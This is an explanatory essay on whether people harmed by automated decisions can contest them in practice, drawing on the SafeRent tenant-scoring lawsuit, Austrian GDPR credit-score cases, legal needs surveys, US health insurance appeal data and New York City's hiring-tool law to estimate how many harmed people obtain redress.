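# Who can contest harms from AI systems in practice

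## What contesting an AI harm involves

Employers, landlords, lenders, insurers and government agencies use AI systems to make or inform decisions about who gets a job, a home, a loan or a benefit. Some of those decisions are wrong, and AI products can also injure people or cost them money. Redress means correcting the decision, paying compensation or changing the system that caused the harm. Many places have laws that give people rights to redress. Contestability is whether an affected person can in practice challenge the decision or harm and get it changed or compensated. Since the 1970s, researchers on access to justice have studied the gap between having a right and being able to use it, but mostly in disputes with landlords, employers and shops rather than disputes about algorithms.

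### One refusal, stage by stage

In May 2021 Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, received an email from the company that managed a block of flats she hoped to move into, saying that a "third-party service" had turned her down. The service was SafeRent, which scores rental applicants for landlords. It had given her 324 on a scale from 200 to 800, and the building required at least 443. Louis had a low credit score and some card debt, but according to the Guardian's *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024), she also had a glowing reference from her landlord of 17 years and a housing voucher, a public subsidy that guaranteed the new landlord part of the rent. Bedayn (2024) reported in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* that she ended up in a flat that cost $200 more and was in a less desirable area.

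Her complaint went through every stage, which makes it easy to follow but not at all typical. SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court made a final decision on whether the refusal broke the law, and her lawyers' claims in the *Amended complaint* (2022) remain allegations.

A person has to learn of a harm before they can contest it. Louis got an email that mentioned a scoring service, but many people get less. The privacy group noyb (2025) took up the case of an Austrian man whom an energy supplier had refused as a customer because of an automated credit score, without telling him he had been scored. The Austrian data protection authority found the scoring unlawful, and noyb expected the companies to appeal. People were refused without reasons long before AI, but now they also cannot tell whether a machine took part. TechEquity's *Screened out of housing* (2024) reports that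 almost two-thirds of 400 surveyed landlords in California had received tenant reports with some AI-generated score or recommendation.

The person must then see the harm as somebody's fault, and in Louis's case two companies were involved. The managers told her that the software alone had rejected her, but SafeRent's report showed that the managers had set the minimum score. Both accounts were partly true. According to the complaint, SafeRent alone controls the formula and gives landlords only the final score, while landlords choose the minimum with SafeRent's advice. A manager at another property wrote of failed applicants, "We really don't need to know anything else." Clerks have long blamed the rules or their superiors, but now the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it on people, are often separate firms. The deployer can reverse a decision, but only the developer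 knows the reason for it.

The challenger must then prove her case. SafeRent's 11-page report did not explain how the score was calculated. The firm named the broad ingredients, such as credit records, bankruptcies and evictions, but not their weights. SafeRent marketed the model as "rules-based", and some people would not call it AI, but the label made no difference to Louis's position. What a challenger must prove depends on what she disputes. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) separates the explanation of a decision, meaning the facts and process behind it, from its justification, meaning the norm that makes those facts a good reason. Louis did not dispute the facts. She told the Guardian, "I knew my credit wasn't good." Her lawyers attacked the justification, arguing that old card debts reveal little about whether the rent will be paid when housing authorities pay on average 73%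 of it.

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked the firm for her score, it gave her one that indicated excellent credit (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025, *Explaining credit scores*). She had little basis for disputing the facts because she could not find out which facts the operator had received. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets. Credit agencies kept their methods secret long before machine learning, but landlords who cannot explain their own refusals are a newer problem.

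A forum is a place where someone has the power to decide the challenge. The managers of Louis's building offered none. Their staff told her, "we do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome." She went to a federal court with support that few rejected renters have: a second renter, a local non-profit, a legal aid office, a consumer law centre and a private law firm that specialises in large cases. The US Department of Justice also filed a formal statement in January 2023, according to its page for *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*.

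She won a settlement in which SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, to stop scoring applicants with vouchers or recommending for or against them. The same model had scored applicants at hundreds of properties, so a renter who didn't contest a refusal and applied elsewhere could get the same score again. Errors in national benefit rules have always affected people across a whole country, but private landlords used to make their mistakes separately. Renters lose that protection when landlords share a scoring system, though one change to the system can also help everyone it scores.

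The last stage is receiving the remedy, and people drop out even there. The *Final Approval Order* (2024) of the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts limited the settlement to voucher-holders who, within set dates, had lost a home in Massachusetts because of their score. They had to file a claim and verify it by 9 December 2024. By then, three and a half years had passed since the email, and Louis never got the flat.

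CK complained to the data protection authority and then went through several courts, a route that *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) summarises. She won a final ruling that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. She then had to ask another court to enforce the ruling. That court was unsure what the firm had to disclose, so it referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the firm must describe, intelligibly, which of her data it used and how. The litigation concerned only her right to an explanation, not the phone contract or the operator's pass mark.

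Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since held that the right to such an explanation arises only if an automated decision has actually had a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. A person who suspects a hidden decision may therefore need to show that it happened before she can demand the information that would reveal it.

### Naming, blaming, claiming

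The terms for these early stages come from *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980). The paper starts with an injury that nobody has noticed, such as cancer in a person who lives downwind of a nuclear test site and does not know she is ill. Naming occurs when she recognises that something has injured her. Blaming occurs when she attributes the injury to the fault of a person or organisation and believes that something could be done about it. Claiming occurs when she takes her complaint to that person or organisation and asks for a remedy. If they refuse, offer less or stall, the claim becomes a dispute, and most legal institutions have nothing to work on until then.

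Their example of asbestos shows how much can depend on the first step. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once they stopped regarding this as normal. Blaming then meant choosing between the employer and the insulation manufacturer, so the divided responsibility that Louis met has a long history.

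Felstiner and his co-authors held that most injuries never lead to a complaint to the party responsible. They had only a few studies to go on, but thirty years of surveys have supported their claim. The American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* concludes that most people do not see their problems as legal ones and do not take them to lawyers or courts. One cause is that people who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury or voice a grievance about it. A credit or tenancy score seems especially likely to prompt self-blame because it is presented as a measurement of the applicant. Louis knew her credit was poor and could easily have accepted that as the explanation and not complained.

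Felstiner and colleagues suspected that reforms at the late stages of a dispute, such as fee waivers and small claims courts, may widen inequality, because they help people who have already named, blamed and claimed, and those people tend to be better placed from the start. They did not measure this, but a right of appeal could have the same effect. However, a visible win at the last stage can also prompt people who had kept silent to start naming and blaming, which a confidential settlement cannot do. In an example from the same paper, hundreds of women telephoned a Chicago television station with similar stories after a woman described on air how she had won damages from the police for a strip search.

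### Why organisations tend to win

The other founding idea concerns what happens once a dispute exists. In his 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter divided litigants by how often they litigate. One-shotters, such as a divorcing spouse or the victim of a car crash, rarely go to court. Repeat players, such as insurers, lenders and prosecutors, handle many similar cases, have little at stake in any single one and can plan for the long run.

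Galanter listed nine advantages of the repeat player, most of which don't depend on a biased judge. The repeat player writes the standard contract and keeps records with later disputes in mind. It has specialists, so each new case costs little to start. It gets to know the court staff. It has a bargaining reputation to protect, which makes its threats credible. It can accept an occasional heavy loss for better results overall, while a one-shotter with everything at stake must avoid the worst outcome. The other four advantages concern rules. The repeat player can lobby for good ones, fight the cases likely to produce a helpful precedent while settling the rest, tell which rules will matter in practice, and pay to see those applied.

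SafeRent's settlement fits that account closely. The court's order bars anyone from using it as evidence of fault, or even as evidence that such claims can proceed as a class. Louis's side received money and a changed product, and the firm avoided a judgment that other renters could cite. SafeRent gave a simpler reason for settling, that litigation is slow and expensive, and both explanations can be true.

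Galanter called his essay speculative, but he cited some supporting figures, including some from a study of 7,900 civil cases in three American cities. Businesses and government bodies brought nearly six in ten of those suits and won more often than individuals did. He also warned that repeat players are not always rich and that some act for the poor. The legal aid office and the consumer law centre behind Louis are repeat players of that sort, and they did much to make the contest more equal.

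*Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, calls Galanter's essay perhaps the most influential article in its field. Another retrospective, *A classic at 25*, objects that success in court has rather little to do with why the powerful do well in life. The objection seems right for AI harms. SafeRent had power over Louis because landlords bought its scores, and it would have had the same power if it had never been to court. The advantages Galanter describes matter to the small minority of people who get as far as a dispute.

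### Four kinds of harm

The cases so far have mostly been adverse decisions, in which an organisation refuses, ends or reduces something that a person sought or had. The person usually knows that something has happened and wants the thing itself soon, so a quick review by someone with authority to change the result suits this harm far better than compensation years later.

Small losses spread over many people are different because no one person loses enough to justify suing. A billing system might overcharge a million customers by €4 each, for a total of €4 million. Galanter's example was a shopper whose grocer sells short weight. Enforcing the claim would cost more than the shopper could recover. Such losses need someone to act for everyone at once, or an automatic refund.

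A serious personal injury, such as one caused by a faulty driving system or a medical tool that misses a tumour, creates a claim large enough to interest a lawyer. But proving what caused the injury is expensive, and the victim, who has only one claim and may be unable to work, is under pressure to accept a low offer. Victims of this kind of harm need either expert evidence and a forum able to weigh it, or a fund that pays without proof of fault.

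Some harms can be detected only with data on many people. Louis could not tell from her own score whether Black and Hispanic voucher-holders as a group scored lower than white applicants, which was central to her legal claim. The useful remedy for such harms is often a change to the system.

One event can be both an adverse decision and a statistical harm, as the refusal Louis received was. Louis needed someone to override the decision within days, but no one could. Treated as a statistical harm, the refusal led to a change in the product years later.

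### The routes, and how to judge them

The available routes differ mainly in who decides and who has to act first.

- In an internal review, the organisation that made the decision looks at it again.
- An ombudsman is an independent body that investigates complaints, usually free of charge and without a court hearing.
- A regulator, such as a data protection authority, can investigate a breach of the law and order the organisation to stop or to explain itself.
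- Tribunals and small claims courts give binding rulings through a simpler procedure than the ordinary courts.
- An individual lawsuit asks a court for a remedy for one person, provided that the law gives that person a right to sue.
- A collective action decides the claims of many people in one case, and covers either those who join or everyone who does not leave.
- A no-fault fund pays people for a defined injury without asking who was to blame, as workers' compensation does.
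- Under automatic compensation, the organisation or a regulator finds the affected people in the records and pays them without waiting for a complaint.

The measure for comparing them is reach: the share of wrongly harmed people who end up with a remedy. Where a route depends on complaints, reach is a product. If *p*₁ is the share of harmed people who learn of the harm, *p*₂ the share of those who see it as someone's fault, and so on through proof, forum, winning and payment, then

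reach = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

If 70% of people get through each of the six stages, reach, the share of harmed people who obtain a remedy, is about 12%. Even if every appeal succeeded, reach would rise only to 17%. It can never exceed the share who pass the stage with the lowest pass rate, so if one harmed person in ten finds out about the harm, a flawless appeal system still leaves nine without a remedy. The success rate of appeals, which organisations often publish, can be high while reach is close to zero.

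It is hard to calculate what share of harmed people contest the harm, because it is hard to count everyone who was harmed. The Guardian put the group in Louis's case at more than 400 people, but that figure doesn't cover everyone whom a SafeRent score wrongly kept out of a home. Felstiner and colleagues suggested two ways to estimate the total. One is to compare the expected number of injuries with the number people know about. If 30% of a population exposed to radiation should develop cancer and only 10% know they are ill, a researcher can infer that two-thirds of the victims don't yet know of their injury, without identifying any of them. The other is to read the documents that contain the harm, such as unfair loan contracts. Scoring systems often leave similar records, so an auditor with access could sometimes count the people wrongly refused directly.

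Reach counts people, regardless of how much each received. Louis is included in the numerator even though she lost the flat and paid more for a worse one.

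## Estimate how many affected people will use a redress route

A forecast for a new redress route has to rely on rates from existing routes, because the new one has no users to count. The forecast is the number of people the AI system is expected to harm wrongly, multiplied by the share likely to get through each stage. Believable values for those shares are harder to find. In legal needs surveys, researchers ask members of the public what problems they have had and what they did about them, so the results include people who never complained. Appeal records, which some organisations must publish, cover millions of real decisions, some of them automated, but do not show why most people did not appeal. Neither source isolates harm from AI, so using their rates means assuming that AI cases would follow a similar pattern.

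### What legal needs surveys count

A good legal needs survey avoids the word "legal". Interviewers go through a list of ordinary situations, such as a faulty purchase, a dispute over rent or a stopped benefit, and ask whether each has happened to the respondent within a set period. They then choose one problem and ask how serious it was, who was at fault, what the person did and how it ended. The American Bar Foundation counts more than 250 such studies in 110 countries and jurisdictions over thirty years. It advises researchers to ask about individuals rather than households, because people know less about what happens to the rest of their household. It also recommends covering three years, because disputes with government agencies take a long time and a shorter period misses people who eventually give up.

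*Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023 Summary report* (Ames, Gallop and colleagues, 2024) describes the Ministry of Justice's survey of 10,324 adults in England and Wales. Most answered online through a panel that Ipsos had recruited at random, and Ipsos gave tablets to panel members without internet access. Another 1,040 answered face to face at home. Half of respondents reported at least one problem in the previous 18 months, and only 11% of those people thought of it as legal when it began. The researchers sorted people by the most formal step they took. Some 12% used a formal process such as a court, tribunal, ombudsman or mediator, 24% went no further than legal or other professional advice, 50% relied on self-help and 8% did nothing. The rest did not know or would not say.

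The 12% overstates how many people set out to use a formal route, because it includes those whom the other side took to court. In Ames, Gallop and colleagues' *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023 Supplementary Findings Volume* (2024), 5% contacted a regulator or ombudsman, 4% used mediation or something like it, and 5% were in a court or tribunal case, but only 3% had started the case themselves. Self-help is also a broad category, which covers reading a government web page, asking a friend and arguing with the company on the phone. Chatbots may have changed what people can achieve through self-help since the survey.

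These rates depend more on the kind of problem than on the kind of person. Among people whose relationship had broken down, 38% used a formal process, while 70% of those with a consumer problem went no further than self-help. About 8% of people with a benefits problem took it to a tribunal or court, and 10% of those with a money problem went to a regulator or ombudsman. A forecast for an AI system that cuts benefits should start from the benefits figure rather than the overall average.

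Seeing a problem as legal makes people more likely to use a formal process, but most users don't see theirs that way at first. In the survey, 11% of people with a problem saw it as legal. Of those, 27% used a formal process, against 9% of the rest. Since 27% of 11% is about 3% of everyone with a problem, and 12% of everyone used a formal process, only around a quarter of users had thought of their problem as legal at the start. An estimate of reach therefore should not multiply by the 11% as if seeing the problem as legal were a required stage. More generally, when rates from different surveys are multiplied together, each rate has to describe people who got through the stage before it, and most published percentages describe everybody.

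Surveys elsewhere show the same broad pattern with different numbers. According to the American Bar Foundation's summary of a 2014 study of a typical American city, respondents saw 9% of their problems as legal and more than half as bad luck, God's plan or just part of life. The World Justice Project's *Global Insights on Access to Justice* (2019) reports that, across 101 countries, 29% of people understood their problem as legal, and 17% said it persisted but they had given up on it. Its press release, *Groundbreaking Study Reveals Unmet Legal Needs Worldwide* (2019), adds that 17% took the problem to an authority or other third party. In the Australian state of Victoria, the Victoria Law Foundation's *Everyday problems and legal need* reports that people described 34% of their problems as legal. The foundation's later volume, *A new perspective*, reports that 12% of problems involved a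 court or tribunal, 12% an ombudsman, regulator or enforcement authority, and 15% mediation, conciliation or arbitration. Because questions and categories differ between countries, a range is safer than any single figure. A reasonable starting estimate seems to be that between an eighth and a fifth of people who notice a problem will take it to an outside body of any kind, though the share in Victoria may be higher.

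Low use is not always a failure. Ames and colleagues asked people who had never considered going to court why not, and the most common answers were that there was no need (35%) and that the matter was too trivial (28%). Only 9% did not know that going to court was possible, and 7% did not know how. Some other answers were less reassuring, such as "Too big a company, I'm small fry," from a person with an employment problem.

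The surveys have a larger gap for AI harms because respondents can report only problems they have noticed. An applicant rejected by a screening tool without explanation may remember an unsuccessful application but no dispute. Survey rates therefore leave out the first stage, noticing the problem. If 30% of wrongly rejected applicants find out, and 12% of those use a formal process, then 3.6% of all wrongly rejected applicants use one. The 30% is invented for illustration, and for most AI systems nobody has measured the real figure.

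### Appeals against American health insurers

Health insurance in the United States has some of the best published records of large-scale refusals. Patients have a right to appeal denied claims, and federal law requires some insurers to report their total denials and appeals. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the reports from HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace where people buy their own insurance. It covers claims for treatment that patients had already received. For in-network care, which is treatment by doctors and hospitals under contract with the insurer, insurers denied about 85 million claims, or 19%.

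Patients appealed to the insurer in at least 262,982 of those cases, or 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, but the counts it prints, 165,863 out of 262,982, come to 63%, perhaps because the government withholds counts below ten. Insurers therefore reversed roughly 89,000 to 97,000 denials. Patients who lose may be able to take some types of claim to an independent reviewer, and they did so for at least 5,881 claims, about seven for every 100,000 denials.

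The appeal rate is higher among people who noticed a problem. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta et al., 2024) found that fewer than half of insured adults who received an unexpected bill challenged it, even by contacting the insurer or the doctor's office. In KFF's 2023 consumer survey, one in ten of those who had had a problem with their insurance filed a formal appeal. The 0.3% rate is a share of all denied claims, including many that no patient worried about. Any appeal rate quoted for an AI scheme has to come with its denominator, because the choice can change the rate thirtyfold.

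Reach is harder to calculate than the appeal rate, because only wrong denials count and nobody knows how many there were. The appeal rate squeezes several stages of the product (learning of the denial, blaming the insurer, assembling a case, finding the forum) into one number. Write *a* for the share of denials that people appeal, *s* for the share of appeals that succeed and *w* for the share of denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrected a wrong denial, then

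reach = (*a* × *s*) ÷ *w*

For the marketplace, *a* × *s* is 0.31% × 34%, or about 0.1% of denials. The values of *w* used here are illustrations, not estimates. If 10% of denials were wrong, that is 8.5 million, and 89,000 reversals give a reach of about 1%. If 2% were wrong, reach was about 5%. Counting every external appeal as a further win would raise these figures only to 1.1% and 5.6%. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, *w* equals *s*, and reach falls to the appeal rate, 0.3%. Appeals could have reached at least half of the wrongly denied claims only if no more than about one denial in 480 was wrong.

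These figures count claims, and one patient may have several. Estimating the number of patients would require records that link each patient's claims, which the federal data do not provide.

### Why some refusals draw more appeals

Other parts of the same industry have appeal rates dozens of times higher. Medicare is the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, and about half its members get their cover through private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans require prior authorisation, which is the insurer's approval before treatment, for many expensive services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that the plans refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

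| Refusals | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34–37% | 0.1% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare prior authorisation, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| – ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| – certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
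| – certain medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. In traditional Medicare, medical equipment appeals had by far the highest success rate, but medical equipment also had the smallest share of refusals reversed because hardly anyone appealed.

Timing probably explains much of the difference between 0.3% and 11.5%. A patient refused before treatment is left without something she needs now, and her doctor has a reason to fight for it. After treatment, the dispute is about who pays. AI refusals of jobs, flats and benefits can be as urgent as refusals before treatment, but the person affected usually has no equivalent of the doctor to help contest them. Procedure may matter too. Under the same Medicare rules, appeal rates ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. The overall rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to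 11.5% in 2024.

A newer rule makes insurers in several markets publish prior-authorisation figures on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures for the largest insurers. Medicare Advantage plans denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. In Medicaid managed care, where private insurers run the public scheme for people on low incomes, the figures were 14% and 47%, and in the federal marketplace they were 18% and 43%. The 67% is not directly comparable with the previous year's 80.7%, because the new analysis covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests and medicines.

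One possible reason for Medicare Advantage's higher reversal rate is that a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer when a plan upholds its own denial. The other two markets have no similar rule. The health department's inspector general has suggested that plans review first appeals more carefully when they know an outsider will review any denial they uphold. This explanation is plausible, but the markets differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the effect of changing this rule alone.

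### What appeal rates cannot show

According to KFF, a reversal may mean that the insurer should have approved the request at once, or that the first request lacked a document that the appeal supplied. A high success rate therefore doesn't prove that most refusals are wrong. In New York, the share of appealed denials that were reversed rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. That rise could reflect worse first decisions, or patients and doctors getting better at picking cases they can win.

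Cases that nobody appeals are harder still to judge. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* notes that insurers need not give reasons for denials or break them down by type of service. The marketplace data do include reasons, but 36% fall under "other" and 25% are administrative, which includes duplicate claims and missing information. Another 13% are for services the policy excludes, and only 5% are for treatment judged medically unnecessary. Denying a duplicate claim is correct, so an applicant for redress would gain nothing by contesting it.

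Many mistakes also get fixed without a formal appeal. KFF's 85 million excludes claims that an insurer denied and then paid after the doctor's office resubmitted them. Weinreb and Landon (2026), in *Variation in medical claim denials*, followed 234 million claims from 2019 through every submission and treated any resubmission as an appeal. On that definition, insurers eventually paid between 46% and 73% of the value they had first denied, depending on the type of insurance and service. These figures are compatible with the marketplace's 0.3% because they measure different things. They suggest that billing offices, whose staff know the codes and whose employers want the money, are the correction system that works best in American health insurance, but a person whom an AI system turns down for a flat has no such office to act for them.

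The records also do not separate refusals made by AI from those made by a clerk, so they cannot support a separate appeal rate for machine decisions. KFF notes that insurers already process claims with proprietary automated systems that the public knows very little about. Plaintiffs in several class actions, including one over an insurer's prediction tool, allege that algorithms wrongly denied claims. The data come from a heavily automated process that still involves people, which is probably close to how most organisations will use AI.

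### Who drops out

People who appeal health insurance denials are not a random sample of those denied. *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024) surveyed 1,340 American adults about coverage denials and added 110 interviews. Less affluent people were significantly less likely to appeal, as were people who underestimated how often appeals succeed. The study attributes many of the missing appeals to administrative burden, meaning the effort of learning what to do, the paperwork and time required, and the stress. This evidence suggests that such burdens, sometimes defended as a way to filter out weak claims, also filter out discouraged people, whatever the strength of their claims.

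How often people challenge a decision and win differs by income, but not always by much. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* reports on a study by Michal Horný and colleagues of 51,299 denied claims of people with private insurance. Patients with household incomes below $50,000, or their doctors, were less likely to challenge a denial and less likely to win. OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025) reports that insurers reversed roughly 48% of denials for low-income households and 52% for those above $100,000. The researchers could not see whether the patient or the doctor's office had started the challenge. Poorer patients may lose partly because their doctors have fewer billing staff. Weinreb and Landon found that providers serving many poor patients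 recovered 46% of the value insurers had denied on professional claims, compared with 51% for other providers, although the difference ran the other way for outpatient claims.

Initial refusals can be much more unequal. For preventive care, *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found that insurers denied 2.11% of claims from households with incomes under $30,000 and 1.02% from those with $100,000 or more. Combining these rates with the reversal rates above, about 110 of every 10,000 claims would remain denied for the poorer group and 49 for the richer. This estimate is rough because the two sets of rates cover different income bands and services. Nearly all of the gap comes from the first decision. If an AI system makes more mistakes about poor applicants, more of them would be left without a remedy even if everyone used the appeal route equally.

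In the survey for England and Wales, people on means-tested benefits were more likely than people on no benefits to get professional help and go no further (32% against 21%), while households with more than £60,000 a year relied more on self-help. This need not contradict the American findings on income, because contact with advisers and courts is a poor measure of access. In Victoria, for example, people with the lowest skills and confidence were far more likely than others to have someone bring a case against them. Whether people got the help they needed is a better measure. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, found in a 2023 survey of 17,688 people that 32% of those with a legal need did not have it met. The share was higher for households under £32,000. The Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022) found that low-income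 Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems.

The same pattern holds for disability. Ames and colleagues found that 14% of people with a long-term health condition or disability used a formal process, compared with 10% of others, but those with a condition or disability also had more serious problems. The Legal Services Board found more unmet need among people whose disability limited them a lot. A scheme could therefore be failing disabled people even if they use it more than average.

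Confidence predicts whether people contest a decision better than education does. Horný's team found no link between education and contesting a denial, and in England and Wales people with degrees were slightly more likely than average to do nothing. Of people with high confidence in handling legal problems, 16% used a formal process, compared with 8% of those with low confidence, though Ames and colleagues caution that going through a process may change how confident people feel. The Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner's *Report of the Pilot Victorian Legal Understanding and Lawyer Use Survey* (2025) found that, among people who sought help, those with low confidence were far more likely to get none.

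The Victoria Law Foundation found that how much law people knew had little bearing on what they did or how it turned out. Practical skills, such as dealing with forms and explaining a problem in writing, were associated with better outcomes, although most of the link between skills and unmet legal need disappeared once the researchers allowed for problem type and demographics. Even so, the result supports spending on a simpler form rather than on a campaign to teach people their rights. Horný also proposes an online form that would let people contest a claim at any hour, because he suspects that those in low-paid jobs cannot spend hours on the phone to an insurer.

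### A forecast with numbers in it

Suppose a lender's AI system will refuse 40,000 people a year, and a test on past cases suggests that 5% of refusals, or 2,000, will be wrong. These figures are invented, but appeal rates can be taken from existing routes. At the marketplace rate of 0.3%, the scheme would receive about 120 appeals a year. At the Medicare Advantage rate of 11.5%, it would receive 4,600. That range is too wide for a staffing plan, but comparing the new route with the existing ones can narrow it. The higher rate is more plausible if a refusal harms borrowers immediately, the form is short and someone with expertise has a reason to help. If borrowers must find the scheme themselves and argue alone, the lower rate is more plausible.

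Caseload and reach need separate forecasts because most appeals may come from people the lender was right to refuse. If the 2,000 wrongly refused people appeal at the average rate, between 6 and 230 will appeal. If they are twice as likely to appeal, the range is 12 to 460. Even if 460 appeal and four in five succeed, reach is about 18%. These estimates assume that everyone learns of the refusal and realizes it might be wrong, and they halve if only half do.

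Once the scheme opens, its operator can replace the borrowed rates with its own if it records the numbers of refusals, appeals and reversals. Percentages without these counts can be ambiguous. American insurers, for example, need publish only percentages under the new prior-authorisation rule, so a reported success rate of 0% can mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. Appeal records also can't show what share of all refusals were wrong. Estimating that share requires checking a sample of the refusals that nobody contested. If reviewers recheck 400 of them at random and find 20 errors, the error rate among uncontested refusals is about 5%, give or take two percentage points.

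## Make sure people can find out and prove what happened

The forecast for the lender's scheme assumed that every borrower learns of the refusal and realises it might be wrong. People affected by an AI system may do neither, but a designer can make both more likely by deciding what the deployer must tell them and when. A borrower who suspects a mistake then needs evidence, and the deployer and developer hold nearly all of it.

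### When to give notice

A deployer can tell people about an AI system before using it, when it refuses them, or only if they ask.

Notices sent before a decision go to everyone, including the majority who will never have anything to dispute. They are useful to people who have a real alternative, such as a disabled applicant who can ask for a different test, but most others will skip them. Website privacy notices also go to everyone, and *Null Compliance* (2024) cites research showing that reading them all would take a person hundreds of hours a year.

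A notice sent with a refusal reaches people who have a reason to read it. American credit law requires lenders to tell the people they turn down the main factors in the decision, such as a high ratio of debt to income. The email to Mary Louis was also a notice of refusal, but it gave less detail.

Disclosure on request probably reaches the fewest people. According to *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), organisations receive two to five requests for personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) each year for every 1,000 people whose data they hold. At the top of that range, ten of the lender's 2,000 wrongly refused borrowers would ask for their data. The real number would presumably be higher, because people who have just been refused a loan have more reason to ask than the average customer. But they would still have to suspect that a machine was involved, and in Austria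 they might have to prove it.

Notice with the refusal therefore looks like the best default for adverse decisions. The notice should name the AI system and its developer, give the main reasons and the data used, and say how to challenge the decision and by when. This leaves a large gap, because some people never receive a refusal. A job applicant whom a ranking tool puts in 400th place may hear nothing. A notice rule for hiring needs a date after which silence counts as a rejection and the employer has to send the notice.

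### New York City's hiring law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to tell job candidates at least ten business days before screening them with an automated tool, and to say which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it. The employer must also have an independent auditor check the tool every year for race and sex bias, and must publish a summary of the audit. The city began enforcing these duties in July 2023.

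That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the documents as job seekers might. They spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, checking company websites and profiles on two job sites. *Null Compliance* reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average, and often gave up. They did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. Employers who recruit at Cornell are also not typical.

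An outsider who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer has no tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law, so the figures do not show that about 95% of employers broke the law. The study calls this situation "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two firms with the same software can therefore have different duties, and employers judge for themselves whether they meet the test. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

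Employers also have a motive to withhold an unfavourable audit, because it could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Federal guidance treats a group's selection rate as suspicious when it is less than 0.8 times the rate of the group selected most often. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below that threshold, but several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about the tools in general.

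Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, has depended on complaints. Auditors from the state comptroller's office found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received only two about these tools in the first two years, to June 2025 (Hoodline, 2026). One reason was that callers had trouble reaching the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls never got there. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. But if real complaints were lost at the same rate as the test calls, two would imply only about eight attempts, in a city with millions of workers. A likelier explanation is that candidates who receive no notice can't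 tell that the employer should have sent one, which makes complaints a bad way to enforce a duty to inform.

Inspection worked little better. The department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The commissioner at the time had already told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new money for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). After the state audit, the department promised better training and record-keeping. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but declined to research why there were so few complaints. Without that research, the low number of complaints is not reassuring. The department may become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes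 a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a bigger budget and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities.

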